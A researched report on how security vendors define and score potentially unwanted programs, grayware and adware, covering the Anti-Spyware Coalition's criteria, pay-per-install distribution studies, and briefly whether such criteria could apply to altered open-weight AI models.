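# Criteria for classifying potentially unwanted programs and grayware, and whether they fit altered AI models

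## What a potentially unwanted program is

A potentially unwanted program (PUP) is software that a security product flags as probably unwelcome but doesn't classify as malware. Malware compromises the security of a user's device or data. Ransomware, for example, encrypts a disk and demands payment. A PUP does something milder, usually to make money and usually with some form of permission from the user. Microsoft and some other vendors use the term potentially unwanted application (PUA) instead. Grayware is an older, looser term for everything between clean software and malware.

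A hypothetical free weather program shows an accurate forecast on the desktop. It also opens pop-up advertisements, which makes it adware, software that earns money by showing or inserting advertisements. During installation, it changes the browser's home page to a search site that pays the program's maker for each visitor. The end-user license agreement (EULA), the contract a user accepts during installation, mentions both the ads and the home page change, but only far down in the text. The user scrolls past all of it and clicks "I agree".

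Antivirus companies' original tests do not catch this program. Aryeh Goretsky, a researcher at the antivirus company ESET, told WeLiveSecurity (2011), ESET's own blog, that vendors used to make binary decisions. A virus copied itself, and a Trojan horse claimed to do one thing while covertly doing another. The weather program does not copy itself, and its license discloses the rest of what it does. But if the antivirus product classifies it as clean, the user gets no help with the pop-ups or the altered browser, and many people think they bought the product to deal with such problems.

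Some users would also object to losing a potentially unwanted program. David Harley, then ESET's director of malware intelligence, pointed out in WeLiveSecurity's *Adware, Spyware and Possibly Unwanted Applications* (2008) that such a program may do something its user finds useful, or may come with another program the user wants enough to put up with the intrusion. Makers also have ordinary commercial reasons for adding unwanted components. Goretsky described legitimate software companies that did so because competition had cut their license revenue.

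Researchers at the security company Trend Micro consulted its legal department before adding spyware (software that gathers information about its users without their knowledge) to the detection database. Spyware makers felt entitled to intrude because someone had visited a site or downloaded a program. By contrast, Trend Micro's Hansmann told Network Computing, the author of the Netsky worm would never have a lawyer write to demand that the company stop blocking it. In June 2008, Virus Bulletin's *The good, the bad and the blurring boundaries* suggested that working out the legal position of a piece of code could take longer than analyzing it.

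Harley admitted that before joining the industry he had thought the category "slightly weaselly", a way to say "you don't want this" without getting sued. He later accepted it, partly because security companies need protection from "crooks with smart lawyers" and partly because users' tastes differ. Both motives have shaped the category, and outsiders can't easily tell them apart. A vendor may label a program a PUP because it is unsure whether its customers want the program, or because it is quite sure they don't but wants to avoid a lawsuit.

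### Where the names came from

The security industry was debating how to treat potentially unwanted programs before it had agreed on a name for them. In its December issue, Virus Bulletin (2002) published an article by Andreas Marx on porn dialers, programs that made a computer's modem call expensive numbers. Dialers began as a way to pay for things online but had become a tool for fraud. Marx asked whether to classify them as malware and whether security products should detect them at all.

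The term "grayware" followed within two years. Trend Micro's *GRAY_GEN*, an entry in the company's threat encyclopedia, dates the coinage to 2004, and Fortinet's *FortiGate-100A Administration Guide*, dated 3 December 2004, already has a section on it. The two companies used the term somewhat differently. Fortinet defined grayware as unsolicited commercial software, often installed without the user's consent or knowledge. Trend Micro's list includes adware and dialers, but also password crackers, remote administration tools and hacking tools, which people often seek out.

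Malwarebytes' *How To Avoid PUPs* credits McAfee with the term "potentially unwanted program." By its account, the makers of these programs argued that their download agreements contained everything needed for consent, so the programs shouldn't be grouped with spyware, and McAfee came up with a softer name. This account is a later retelling by a competitor, but it fits the date of McAfee's white paper *Counting Spyware Detections* (March 2005), which uses the phrase throughout.

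That paper also shows how little the vendors agreed on. In September 2004 McAfee compared the number of detections that anti-spyware products listed, and the figures ranged from 384 to 118,060. Much of the spread arose because some vendors counted every file and registry key (a Windows settings entry) as a separate detection. Some of it came from disagreement about how to classify programs. Nearly 70% of the files in the encyclopedia of one rival, PestPatrol, fell into categories that McAfee generally treated as Trojan horses. McAfee had a motive for belittling the numbers, because its own consumer product had the lowest count. But it was right that researchers had a definition of a virus precise enough to write as mathematics and that nobody had one for spyware.

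The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had sought a consensus definition of spyware at a workshop in April 2004. The staff report, *Monitoring Software on Your PC* (2005), concluded that no such definition was possible until people settled what counts as adequate consent and how much harm is enough. Its main example was adware. Some participants called adware spyware whenever users had not received clear notice, and others apparently did so whenever it produced pop-ups. Some definitions excluded it because it did not monitor anyone. Seven months after the report, an industry group, the Anti-Spyware Coalition, published a definition based on notice, consent and control (Wagner, *Group Delivers The Meaning of 'Spyware'*, 2005).

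### Five questions

Vendors now publish the criteria they use, and the lists are long. McAfee (2022) has one of the more detailed, eight pages of rules that weigh the risk a program poses against how well its user understands and controls it. Most of the rules there, and in other vendors' lists, come down to five questions:

1. Did the user agree to the program?
2. Did anyone tell the user what it does?
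3. What else came with it?
4. Can the user control it?
5. Can the user remove it?

Consent is harder to judge than it looks. McAfee requires informed consent before a program changes the browser's home page, the default search provider or any security setting. It also accepts license agreements as a way to obtain that consent, so the maker of the weather program can argue that the user agreed by accepting the license. Some participants in the FTC workshop did not think that a line in a EULA about additional software amounted to consent to install it. Trend Micro's *Potentially Unwanted Application* goes further and allows that a program may be unwanted even when the user consented to it. Harley, by contrast, distinguished PUAs from worse kinds of adware and spyware largely by whether a valid EULA existed, though he conceded that the relevant part was probably buried where few would notice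 it. Taken together, these positions imply that accepting the license helps to keep the weather program out of the malware class but is not enough to make it clean.

Disclosure is separate from consent, because a user can agree to a program without learning what it does, as happened here, and a program can disclose a change without giving the user a choice about it. McAfee wants users to have an accurate understanding of a program's behavior and purpose, including after installation. A pop-up advertisement, for example, has to identify the program that produced it. If the weather program's ads carry no label, the user may blame the browser or the open website and won't know what to uninstall.

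The third question is about bundling, which means offering or installing other programs along with the one the user asked for. McAfee permits bundling, but the installer must disclose any compulsory component and, if there is one, let the user cancel the whole installation. It must also keep "Accept" and "Decline" in the same order on every screen, a rule aimed at installers that swap the buttons to catch people clicking quickly. The weather program came alone, but suppose another company starts slipping it into the installer of a free game. McAfee warns that users and scanners may be unable to tell copies spread by objectionable means from copies spread properly, and that it may therefore detect every version, so a maker can end up with the label because of what a distributor did.

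Control applies while the program is running. The user should be able to see that it is active, stop it, and prevent it from loading when the computer starts. Closing one pop-up must not open another.

Removal gets its own rules because these programs are large and leave a lot behind. According to the McAfee white paper, many PUPs are complete software packages with installers, uninstallers, read-me files and EULAs. The roughly 400 detections in the company's consumer anti-spyware product covered about 14,000 files, or 35 per detection, compared with about three per detection in its antivirus database. The same executable file might appear in 15 or more unwanted packages and also in acceptable ones, so identifying a file did not always show whether the program containing it was unwanted. Under the McAfee policy, an uninstaller must remove every functional component and undo the program's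 changes to key settings. A weather program that made a search site the home page would fail if the site remained the home page after the program was uninstalled. The uninstaller also may not require an email address before it removes the program.

Intent is not on the list, although some descriptions of the class rely on it. CSIRT-IE's *Potentially Unwanted Application*, a notice from the Irish government's computer security team, explains that a PUA is technically not malware because its makers do not intend damage. Goretsky also named intent among the things ESET considers. But an analyst can't observe intent, while anyone can run an uninstaller and see what remains. Rules about conduct also give the software maker something specific to fix.

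A program that behaves badly enough is classed as malware instead of potentially unwanted. According to WeLiveSecurity, ESET would stop giving a program the benefit of the doubt and call it a Trojan horse if it gave no indication at all of what it does, was tied to plainly criminal activity such as phishing, or flooded the computer until the owner couldn't use it. Harley's example was Virtumonde, which rarely gave its victims a choice about installation, resisted removal, and produced so much junk that the machine became effectively unusable. He called the line between the two classes "sometimes rather hazy". The weather program, for example, would be a candidate for the malware class if it showed ten times as many pop-ups, but no rule sets the exact number at which it would become malware.

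### What the label changes

A malware verdict normally takes the decision away from the user, while a PUP verdict usually leaves some of it with them. F-Secure, a Finnish security company, spells this out for four classes:

| Class | F-Secure's example | What the product does |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | A word processor | Lets it run |
| Potentially unwanted application | A network monitoring tool | Shows a warning, then lets it run; the user can choose to block such programs |
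| Unwanted application | A bundle that uses a popular program to bring in a second one with aggressive ads | Blocks and quarantines it; the user can exempt it from scanning |
| Harmful | Ransomware | Blocks and removes it |

Quarantine means the product moves the file to a place where it cannot run but the user can still restore it. The weather program could fit either of the middle rows, because F-Secure separates them by whether a program has a "significant number" of undesirable behaviors. The network monitoring tool is there because an administrator may find it useful while the person whose workstation it monitors may not, even though the code is identical for both.

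Other vendors classify these programs differently. Microsoft, which has since defined finer categories, describes PUAs as a gray area in which Windows can warn users and let them decide whether to install. ESET's *Potentially unwanted applications* puts them in a lower-risk category than Trojans or worms because a user may find the benefits worth the risk. An old McAfee user guide advised customers to remove a blocked PUP if they did not recognize it, or if they had not accepted a license agreement or installed it as part of a bundle. Otherwise they could mark it as trusted, and the product would not detect it again. The owner of the weather program had accepted its license by clicking "I agree", so they had grounds to keep it under that advice.

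Default settings probably matter more than any of these dialogs, because a product shows them only if it is looking for PUPs. In 2004, Fortinet shipped new grayware categories switched off. Years later Fortinet's *Techniques*, a chapter in the handbook for version 6.0 of its firewall software, still described grayware scanning as an option that an administrator had to turn on by typing a command. eWeek's *Spyware Needs to Go* complained that many antivirus programs could remove adware and spyware but didn't by default. Goretsky defended leaving the choice to customers because the computers belong to them. That argument is fair for people who know the setting exists, but the person who scrolled past the weather program's license is unlikely to have read the antivirus menus more carefully.

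Optional detection also makes it difficult to tell whether a security product works. Goretsky told WeLiveSecurity that the same product can score very differently on the same set of programs depending on its configuration, and that testers have no obvious way to score a verdict of "potentially" unwanted. Such a verdict could count as a detection, a miss or a false alarm.

### The same questions for AI models

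People now download AI models from strangers, as well as software, and run them on their own machines. An open-weight model is an AI model whose numerical parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A model made by modifying those weights is a derivative. Its maker can publish it on a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face that hosts models for download, along with a model card, a page stating the model's origin, uses and limits. A safety-removed derivative is one altered so that it no longer refuses requests the original would refuse. A behavior-altered derivative is one whose maker has deliberately changed its answers in some other way, which the card may or may not mention. Either kind can contain nothing an antivirus scanner would recognize as malicious code and still differ from the original in ways that matter a good deal to the person running it or to other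 people. It is an open question whether the criteria of consent, disclosure, bundling, control and removal can classify such models as they classify the weather program, and whether a label between clean and malicious would suit the models that fail them.

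## The Anti-Spyware Coalition's definition and risk model

The Anti-Spyware Coalition, a group of security companies, internet companies and consumer advocates, wrote a shared version of these criteria between 2005 and 2007. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a public-interest group in Washington, ran the coalition, whose members included Microsoft, AOL, Yahoo, McAfee and Trend Micro.

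An earlier group, the Consortium of Anti-Spyware Technology Vendors (COAST), had just collapsed after it admitted an adware company. Webroot, an anti-spyware vendor, had helped to found COAST in October 2003. COAST admitted 180solutions early in 2005, and Webroot left three weeks after the announcement. In a statement quoted in MediaPost's *Webroot Defects From Anti-Spyware Group COAST*, Webroot objected to COAST as "a certification body or as a marketing tool". 180solutions said it had already made changes to its adware that COAST had suggested. Two more founders also left, eWeek reported, and a fourth, Lavasoft, had already gone, accusing COAST's leadership of concentrating on revenue.

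CDT called a first meeting in April 2005 and tried to avoid a repeat. Every existing member had to approve each new member, according to eWeek's *Next Anti-Spyware Group Pushes for Standards* (2005). The new group's spokesman, David McGuire, told Wagner (2005) in *Tech Coalition Seeking Input to Define Spyware* that the group would not certify or sanction software.

The vendors had a practical reason to want shared definitions, because adware makers were disputing their verdicts one at a time. In March 2005 Computer Associates stopped detecting the products of Claria, an adware company, while it considered Claria's appeal, then resumed after consumers complained. In July Microsoft changed its recommended action for Claria's software from "Quarantine" to "Ignore". BetaNews' *Coalition Offers Definition for 'Spyware'* reported Microsoft's change and noted that shared definitions might help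 vendors avoid lawsuits from advertising companies.

The coalition published a 13-page draft on 12 July. Virus Bulletin's *Spyware defined* (2005) reported that the draft contained the definition, a glossary, safety tips for consumers and a procedure for software makers who thought a vendor had labeled them unfairly. No vendor had to adopt any of it. CDT's associate director, Ari Schwartz, told eWeek's *Coalition Publishes Spyware Guide* (2005) that he also wanted comments from 180solutions, Claria and other companies with a reputation for spyware, since they were "part of the public". The coalition received almost 400 comments from organizations and individuals, according to SC Magazine's *Anti-Spyware Coalition agrees spyware definition*, and published the final text on 27 October.

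### What the definition covers

The coalition defined "spyware and other potentially unwanted technologies". In the October text, which The Register (2005) set out in full, a technology belongs to this class if someone deploys it "without appropriate user consent" or implements it "in ways that impair user control" over any of three things:

- material changes to the user's experience, privacy or system security
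- the use of the user's system resources, including which programs are on the computer
- the collection, use and distribution of the user's personal or other sensitive information

A program qualifies if it lacks appropriate user consent or impairs the user's control over changes, resources, or data.

*fyi Industry looks to unite again to tackle spyware* (Kobielus, 2005), a blog post about the July draft, quoted the list with "and" before the last item. Read strictly, that wording would exclude a program that interfered with only one or two of the three. Virus Bulletin quoted the same passage with "or". The October text has "and/or", which removes the ambiguity.

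Under the coalition's definition, collecting personal information counts only when the program impairs the user's control over that collection. *Anti-spyware coalition publish guidelines on risks* (2005), an Associated Press story published by News On 6, summarized the definition as if collection alone made a program a potential threat, which would include every email program.

The July draft had no consent condition. It covered impaired control and added that users would want to know about such technologies and should be able to "easily remove or disable" them. The October wording dropped that sentence and put consent first. News On 6 reported that little had changed, and the two versions do classify most programs the same way, because software that installs itself secretly also takes away control over what is on the computer. The weather program could be an exception. Under the July text,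 its maker could argue that the user can change the home page back in a minute and so has lost no control, but under the October text the maker would also have to defend a click on "I agree" as appropriate consent.

The definition does not specify what counts as "appropriate", a gap BetaNews had complained about in July. David Fewer, a lawyer at a Canadian internet policy clinic associated with the coalition, gave more concrete criteria in CDRinfo's *New anti-spyware alliance is formed*. He said that during installation the user should learn clearly what the program does and give permission for it, and that afterwards the user should be able to remove it.

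The coalition put adware and spyware under one broad name, so it never had to decide whether adware is a kind of spyware, a question over which adware developers had sued anti-spyware vendors. It reserved "spyware" in the narrow sense for tracking software that lacks adequate notice, consent or control. But the broad name covered a very wide range of software. Kobielus complained of "dynamic scope creep" and suggested that the group rename itself the Anti-Malware Coalition. His complaint was fair, because a worm and the weather program can both satisfy the same condition. The definition therefore can't separate malware from potentially unwanted programs, so classifying programs also requires a measure of how bad they are.

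The list also covers only the user's own experience, computer and information. A person who knowingly installs a password cracker and can remove it at any time has consented and kept control, so the tool falls outside the definition even if the person uses it on someone else's account. The same would be true of an AI model that its owner chose because it no longer refuses requests.

### How the risk model works

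The coalition dealt with severity in a separate document, the risk model description. It released a draft with the October definition and finished the 16-page final version on 12 January 2006. Gilbert (2006) reported in *Anti-spyware guidelines get final version* that the text had changed little from the draft.

EnigmaSoft, the maker of an anti-malware program named SpyHunter, later adapted the model for its own use. EnigmaSoft's *SpyHunter's Threat Assessment Criteria* combines parts of the coalition's document with the company's own rules, so its numerical scale and some of its ratings are not the coalition's. It sets out the procedure in five steps:

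1. Determine how the program gets installed.
2. Install it and find out which areas it affects.
3. Rate the behaviors that raise risk.
4. Rate the factors that show consent.
5. Weigh the risks against the consent and assign a level.

Installation comes first because it can vary between distributors even when the program stays the same. The second step covers privacy, security and user experience, and IT World Canada confirms that the coalition used these three areas. A single program may affect all three, for example by uploading browsing records (privacy), turning off a firewall (security) and showing unexpected ads (user experience).

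For the third step, the coalition gave each behavior a general weight of high, medium or low. The table shows examples of its ratings, as News On 6, Gilbert and MediaPost's *Anti-Spyware Group Issues Final Guidelines* reported them:

| Risk | Behavior |
|---|---|
| High | Installing without the user's permission or knowledge; spreading by mass email; intercepting email or instant messages without consent; interfering with competing programs; showing ads with no sign of which program produced them |
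| Medium | Changing the browser's home page or search engine; showing ads in a pop-up with a label; starting the installation from a site designed for children |
| Low | Collecting information with cookies; showing ads that clearly belong to their source program |

Advertising appears at all three levels, and the risk is higher when users have difficulty tracing an ad back to its program. The coalition did not object to advertising itself. In guidelines quoted in BetaNews' *Coalition Posts Spyware Risk Guidelines*, it acknowledged that ads can pay for a product and that remote control lets support staff diagnose a fault, given "proper notice, consent, and control".

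The fourth step similarly ranks evidence of consent. A program that people download separately, in a clearly labeled package, scores high. For bundled software, MediaPost's *Anti-Spyware Group Pushes Guidelines* reported that opting in counted as a high indication of consent and a mention in the EULA alone as a low one. This ranking partly clarifies what "appropriate" means, but it sets no minimum. EnigmaSoft uses three levels of consent. A bundled component earns Level 2 if the user can opt out and Level 3, the most active form of consent, if the user must opt in.

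Easy removal also counts as evidence of consent. This makes more sense if consent is ongoing than if a person gives it once, during installation, since a good uninstaller can't show what the person understood then. Someone who could remove a program in two clicks and has kept it for a year probably doesn't mind it, or hasn't noticed it, so visibility also has to be a factor in the model.

EnigmaSoft examines consent separately for each behavior. A user who agrees to see ads has not agreed to let the program record which sites they visit. EnigmaSoft also considers some behaviors too serious for consent to excuse, such as exploiting a security flaw in other software to install the program.

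The coalition supplied no formula for the last step. Each vendor decided how much a behavior should count and when to quarantine or remove a program. EnigmaSoft converts its findings into a score from 0 to 10, where 0 is safe, 1 to 3 is low, 4 to 6 is medium and 7 to 10 is high. Lavasoft, which had joined the coalition after leaving COAST, had its own points system. Under its *TAI Analysis Criteria*, a program gets 0.8 points for each medium criterion it matches.

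### One toolbar in two versions

Consider an invented browser toolbar that finds discount coupons while its user shops online. It earns money by showing ads, by sending searches to a partner's search engine, and by uploading a record of the shops the user visits, without a name attached. Both versions of the toolbar do all of this. The ratings below combine the coalition's levels with EnigmaSoft's consent levels:

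| | Good version | Bad version |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | A separate, labeled download with a setup the user can cancel (consent Level 3) | Arrives with a free video converter; only the EULA mentions it (low consent) |
| Ads | Inside the toolbar, under its name (low risk) | Pop-ups with no label (high risk) |
| Search engine | Changes only if the user ticks an empty box (medium risk, consent Level 3) | Changes during installation; only the EULA mentions it (medium risk, low consent) |
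| Shopping record | Off until the user turns it on (low risk, consent Level 3) | On from the start; only the EULA mentions it (low risk, low consent) |
| Removal | A working uninstaller in the usual Windows list (consent Level 2) | The uninstaller leaves a component running after a restart (high risk) |

The good version would probably score between 0 and 3. Its only medium-risk behavior is changing the search engine. EnigmaSoft gives that rating to changes made without disclosure or consent, so it doesn't apply here, because the user must tick an empty box to accept the change. The other behaviors are low risk, and the company says it may reclassify a low-level program as safe when the consent factors are strong.

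The bad version has two high-risk behaviors, the unlabeled pop-ups and the broken uninstaller, which put it in the range from 7 to 10. EnigmaSoft typically stops considering consent at that level, so the maker's EULA, which might have been its main defense, makes no difference. Ransomware and keyloggers (programs that record what a user types) fall in the same range. That seems harsh for a coupon toolbar, but the score measures how strongly to warn the user and isn't used to choose between the malware and PUP labels.

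### Whether makers can game the criteria

The maker of the bad toolbar could read the published criteria, then add a small label to each pop-up and repair the uninstaller. This would remove both high-risk behaviors and lower the score to about 4 to 6. The toolbar would still arrive unrequested with a video converter, switch the search engine and record shopping habits, with only a few lines in a EULA as notice. A strict vendor would still detect it, but a lenient one might let it through.

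Alex Eckelberry, the president of the anti-spyware company Sunbelt, had this sort of maneuver in mind when he declined to join the coalition. He told eWeek in June 2005 that adware makers hate appearing in detection databases because users then uninstall their products. An agreed standard would give them "a way out", he said, because they could "simply point to the standard". His objection was that a maker could adjust its program to the letter of the criteria while continuing to annoy people, then present its compliance as a mark of respectability.

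According to EDUCAUSE's *Anti-Spyware Coalition Risk Model Description*, the coalition said that it understood the concern about sidestepping and had written a definition with enough latitude to avoid the problem. Words such as "appropriate" and "impair" do leave vendors room for judgment. The vendor of a strict product can decide that a line in a EULA is not appropriate consent to a new search engine, and still detect the repaired toolbar.

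That same latitude annoyed the adware companies. Sean Sundwall of 180solutions told MediaPost that the final risk model drew appropriate boundaries around the worst behavior but left anti-spyware vendors enough latitude to make the standards "meaningless". His company had reason to want firm rules, since it was suing the vendor Zone Labs over a high-risk classification, but his complaint was accurate. The coalition rated ads with no attribution as high risk, while Lavasoft put ads that don't clearly show their source on its medium list, worth 0.8 of a point per match. A developer therefore could not tell from the coalition's document whether a pop-up would get a product flagged. McGuire replied that CDT did not want to "homogenize anti-spyware technology" and considered diversity a value.

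So the coalition could not satisfy both critics. Exact rules would have told 180solutions where the line was, but they would also have shown every other adware maker how to stop just short of it. Loose rules left room for judgment but were less predictable. Legislators faced the same choice. As a Senate committee considered an anti-spyware bill in 2008, Benjamin Edelman, a spyware researcher at Harvard, warned that we list practices to prohibit "at our peril", because offenders will adopt new ones. Route Fifty's *Spyware bill should focus on behavior, not technology, experts say* (2008) reported that he pointed instead to the broad ban on unfair and deceptive practices that the FTC already enforced. His warning applies with less force to a security vendor, which can change its criteria as soon as it sees a new trick, while a legislature usually takes years.

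Eckelberry's worry also applies more to some criteria than to others. If a maker fixes its uninstaller only to get off a list, users still get an uninstaller that works. A criterion about notice is easier to meet without helping users, because the maker can add another sentence or screen and users may understand no more than before.

The point about respectability stands despite this latitude, because the coalition's documents soon carried some weight and a company could benefit from citing them. Clementi (2006), in *Detection of unwanted software*, referred to the coalition's definitions in a test of security products. When vendors later published shared methods for testing anti-spyware tools, Schwartz told Internet News, in *Security Vendors Team Against Spyware*, that the definitions and risk model had helped make such cooperation possible. The coalition's best protection against lending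 respectability to software makers was its refusal to certify anything. A maker could claim to meet the criteria but had no seal from the coalition. ICSA Labs, a testing company, did plan to certify anti-spyware products against the risk model, but not the programs those products detected. Paid certification of those programs came from other organizations.

### What the best-practices document added

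CIPPIC's *Anti-Spyware Coalition Unveils Two Major Documents for Public Comment* (2007) reported that the coalition published a draft of its best practices on 25 January 2007. A final version followed in March. On the same day as the draft, the coalition also released a paper on what to do when two anti-spyware tools interfere with each other on one computer.

The risk model had mostly described what makes a program unwelcome, while the new document described how a publisher could make tracking, advertising, remote control and similar functions acceptable. According to CDT's *Policy Post 13.2*, from February 2007, the new document expanded on the consent factors and listed five things that count in a program's favor: real value to users, clear notice, appropriate consent and control, security, and a way for consumers to get redress.

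Besides notice, consent and control, which were already in the risk model, the best practices introduced value and redress. Suppose the good version of the coupon toolbar follows every rule about notice and removal but never finds a coupon that works. It does well on the earlier criteria because its user has agreed to the ads and can delete it at any time. Under the best practices, a vendor could still count it against the toolbar that the user gets nothing in return. Redress concerns what happens after something goes wrong, such as whether the user can complain to anyone when the toolbar breaks the browser.

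The coalition wrote mainly for anti-spyware vendors but, as ITBusiness.ca reported, also expected the document to help publishers of potentially unwanted technologies. Eckelberry would have seen that as guidance for the wrong readers. But value is harder to fake than notice, because a publisher can add a label or an extra screen without making a worthless toolbar useful. Value is also harder for an analyst to measure, because one shopper may think a few coupons are worth the ads and another may not. According to CDT, a key tenet of the coalition's definition was that this decision ultimately belonged to the user.

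## Paid bundling and the limits of a consent screen

The Anti-Spyware Coalition counted a user's agreement as evidence that a program was welcome. By the early 2010s, a large industry was making money by getting users to agree. In pay-per-install (PPI), software makers pay others for each installation of their programs. Commercial PPI networks paid once the user had accepted an offer and the program had installed, so the company asking for consent earned nothing if the user refused.

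### How an install gets sold

Suppose the maker of the weather program wants more users than its own website attracts. Thomas, Elices Crespo and colleagues traced how the networks served such customers in *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software* (2016). The trade works like this:

1. The weather program's maker joins a PPI network as an advertiser. It hands over its program and bids a price per install, which it can limit to certain countries.
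2. The owner of a website that offers a free video player joins the same network as a publisher. Registration takes a name, a web address and an estimate of daily installs.
3. The network wraps the video player in its own downloader, and the publisher puts the wrapped version on its site.
4. A user who wants the player runs the downloader, which reports the operating system and browsers to the network's server. The server returns between 5 and 50 offers suited to the user's country.
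5. The downloader drops offers for programs the user already has, along with any offer whose advertiser wants to avoid the user's antivirus product. It then shows up to ten of the rest.
6. The user accepts. The downloader installs the player and the extra programs and reports each success. The advertisers pay the network, which passes a share to the publisher.

Smaller networks also resell their publishers' traffic to larger ones, adding another company to the chain. The weather program's maker may never learn what the publisher told the user or which other programs arrived at the same time. McAfee's warning that a maker can end up with the label because of a distributor's behavior applies to this arrangement.

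Thomas and colleagues reported that prices generally ranged from $0.10 to $1.50 per install. An install brought about $1.50 in the US and about $0.80 in the UK, but often only a few cents outside North America, Western Europe and Japan. The researchers chose not to join a network and relied on the rates that networks and resellers advertised to attract publishers, so actual rates may have differed.

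The advertiser then has to earn the money back from the user. The weather program would earn it through pop-ups and the search site's payments. Makers of "speedup" utilities, another large group of advertisers, showed warnings such as "Attention! 2203 items are slowing down your PC" and charged $30 to $40 for a subscription to fix the problem.

### One click, eight programs

Thomas and colleagues reproduced an installer screen whose "Express Install" option covered eight offers. A user who left it selected and clicked "accept" got all eight programs as well as the one they had wanted. The networks relied on that click as consent. But each of the eight programs might show ads, change the search engine and record browsing, and under EnigmaSoft's version of the coalition's model, consent to each of those behaviors would be examined separately. By that standard, one click had to cover perhaps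 two dozen decisions, most of which the user never saw.

Such a screen still strongly affected how vendors classified the programs. Kotzias, Bilge and Caballero, in *Measuring PUP Prevalence and PUP Distribution through Pay-Per-Install Services* (2016), explained that PUP makers avoid silent installation because most antivirus vendors would then call the program malware. They wrote that a PUP's user approves the installation "consciously or not". Under that rule, a network has a strong reason to show a screen but almost no reason to make it informative, since a confusing screen keeps the programs out of the malware class just as well and a clearer one can only lose the network money.

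Some networks did not follow the rule that Kotzias and colleagues described. Thomas and colleagues found that consent ranged from silent installs to dialogs where the user had to opt out, and that the network decided which to use. The rule is therefore better evidence of how vendors draw the line than of how carefully the trade stayed on one side of it.

Advertisers apparently thought it was worth paying more to stay within the law. Criminal networks that silently install malware paid between $0.01 and $0.18 per install, according to Kotzias and colleagues. In the United States, an install with a consent screen cost roughly ten times as much as one without.

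Often the user had not freely chosen the first program either. Resellers gave publishers ready-made tools for sites whose visitors weren't looking for software. One was a yellow bar across the top of the page with a message that the visitor's Flash player was out of date. Another was a fake video player with a prompt to install a "codec" before watching. Both delivered a pay-per-install (PPI) downloader. Before visitors reached the offer screen, the publisher had already misled them about why they were installing something, and even a completely accurate screen would not have corrected that.

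### What the networks distributed

Thomas and colleagues wrote programs that imitated the downloaders of four of the largest networks: Amonetize, InstallMonetizer, OpenCandy and Outbrowse. The programs requested offers from the networks' servers every hour from January 2015 to January 2016. They collected 446,852 offers, but most were repeats from one hour to the next, and only 1,211 distinct products were among them. The researchers ran the files in an isolated test system, grouped them into families, and looked them up on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines.

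The networks distributed about 160 software families in an average week, and 59% of them were flagged as unwanted by at least one engine. The share was 85% at InstallMonetizer and 20% at OpenCandy, which dealt mostly in games and antivirus products. The advertised programs included Skype, the Opera browser and Ad-Aware, a product of Lavasoft, which was a member of the Anti-Spyware Coalition. The same downloaders could therefore install adware and an antivirus product meant to catch it. The researchers could not tell whether Lavasoft had bought the Ad-Aware installs itself or whether affiliates had bought them in the hope of a commission.

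The strongest evidence against the networks is their effort to avoid detection. Of the distinct offers, 20% came with instructions not to appear on computers that had certain antivirus products, and these offers listed an average of 3.6 brands each. Some offers also checked for virtual machines, the simulated computers in which analysts test suspicious files. Thomas and colleagues thought the checks were more likely meant to evade detection than to guard against publishers who faked installs, because the two kinds of check appeared together. Some advertisers had their program stay inactive for 20 days, by which time few users would connect the new ads with a video player they had installed weeks earlier.

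The networks also tried to evade Google Safe Browsing, which warns users of Chrome and other browsers about dangerous sites and downloads. When Safe Browsing began scanning program files for unwanted software, the networks packed theirs into .zip archives. After Google extended its scans, they switched to rarer formats, and then to password-protected archives with instructions for opening them. The networks would have had little need to evade the scans if they believed users had agreed to the software.

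Safe Browsing produced over 60 million warnings a week about PPI software in the second half of 2015, nearly three times as many as for malware. About 35 million were warnings about a download, and 28 million were full-page warnings to people visiting a site that often distributed such software, so it is a slight overstatement to call them all download attempts, as the paper's summary does. The total covers the whole PPI trade. For the four networks alone, the researchers counted 3.5 million downloads a week, which they considered a minimum because Google had not seen every version of the downloaders.

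### What people had on their computers

Kotzias and colleagues used records from 3.9 million computers whose owners were Symantec customers and had agreed to share data. The records covered January 2013 to July 2014 and showed which programs had downloaded which others. The researchers found software from at least one PUP maker on 54% of the machines. The most widespread of these makers was Perion Network, which had taken over the Conduit toolbar. Its software was on about a million machines, making Perion the 15th most common software company in the data, ahead of the graphics chip maker NVIDIA.

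Much of this software had come from other PUPs. The paper reports that other PUPs made 65% of PUP downloads, but its counts support a higher figure. The researchers could identify the company behind the downloading program for 28.6 million downloads, and in 21.2 million of those, or 74%, it was a PUP maker. The 65% looks like an arithmetic slip. Including the 11.5 million downloads by unsigned programs lowers the share known to have come from a PUP to 53%. By any of these figures, someone who accepted one unwanted program was likely to get more, and the later ones may have had even less to do with what that person wanted.

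The 24 PPI networks in the data accounted for just over a quarter of the downloads with an identifiable source, and companies that paid affiliates directly accounted for another 19%.

Malware mostly spread through other channels. Kotzias and colleagues looked for 70 known malware families and found 5,586 cases in which a PUP had downloaded one of them. They also found about 11,000 cases in which malware had installed PUPs to earn the commission, but these made up only 0.03% of PUP downloads. The search would miss new or unrecognized malware, so the true overlap is probably larger. Still, the overlap they found is small enough to support their conclusion that the two kinds of distribution were largely separate. They suggested that the networks may have turned malware away to protect their standing with security vendors, and that malware makers had cheaper options.

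PUPs differed from malware in that identifiable companies made them, sold them through a separate market, and had reputations to lose. This is fairly good support for having a class between malware and legitimate software.

### How the counting rule changes the answer

The two 2016 studies produced similar percentages, 59% and 54%, but they counted different things under different rules. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020), by some of the same researchers, repeated the count for Android.

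| | PPI offers, 2015 | Windows computers, 2013–2014 | Android devices, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researchers counted | Software families on offer in a week | Computers | Phones and tablets |
| What made software unwanted | One engine flagged it | Its maker had signed files that four engines flagged | Four engines flagged it |
| Share | 59% | 54% | 18.3%, including malware |

A one-engine rule catches more programs, including some that a single overcautious vendor flagged by mistake. In Thomas and colleagues' data, only two engines flagged the backup program My PC Backup, and only three flagged CouponMarvel. Both count as unwanted there but would not under a four-engine rule.

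The Windows study required a valid digital signature as well as flags from four engines. A signature shows which company issued a file, and certificate authorities check that company's identity before it can sign anything. Malware makers rarely pass the check. Kotzias and colleagues therefore counted a file as a PUP if it met both requirements, and did not have to judge its behavior themselves. This method misses unsigned PUPs, and Thomas and colleagues found signatures on only 58% of the advertised programs they collected.

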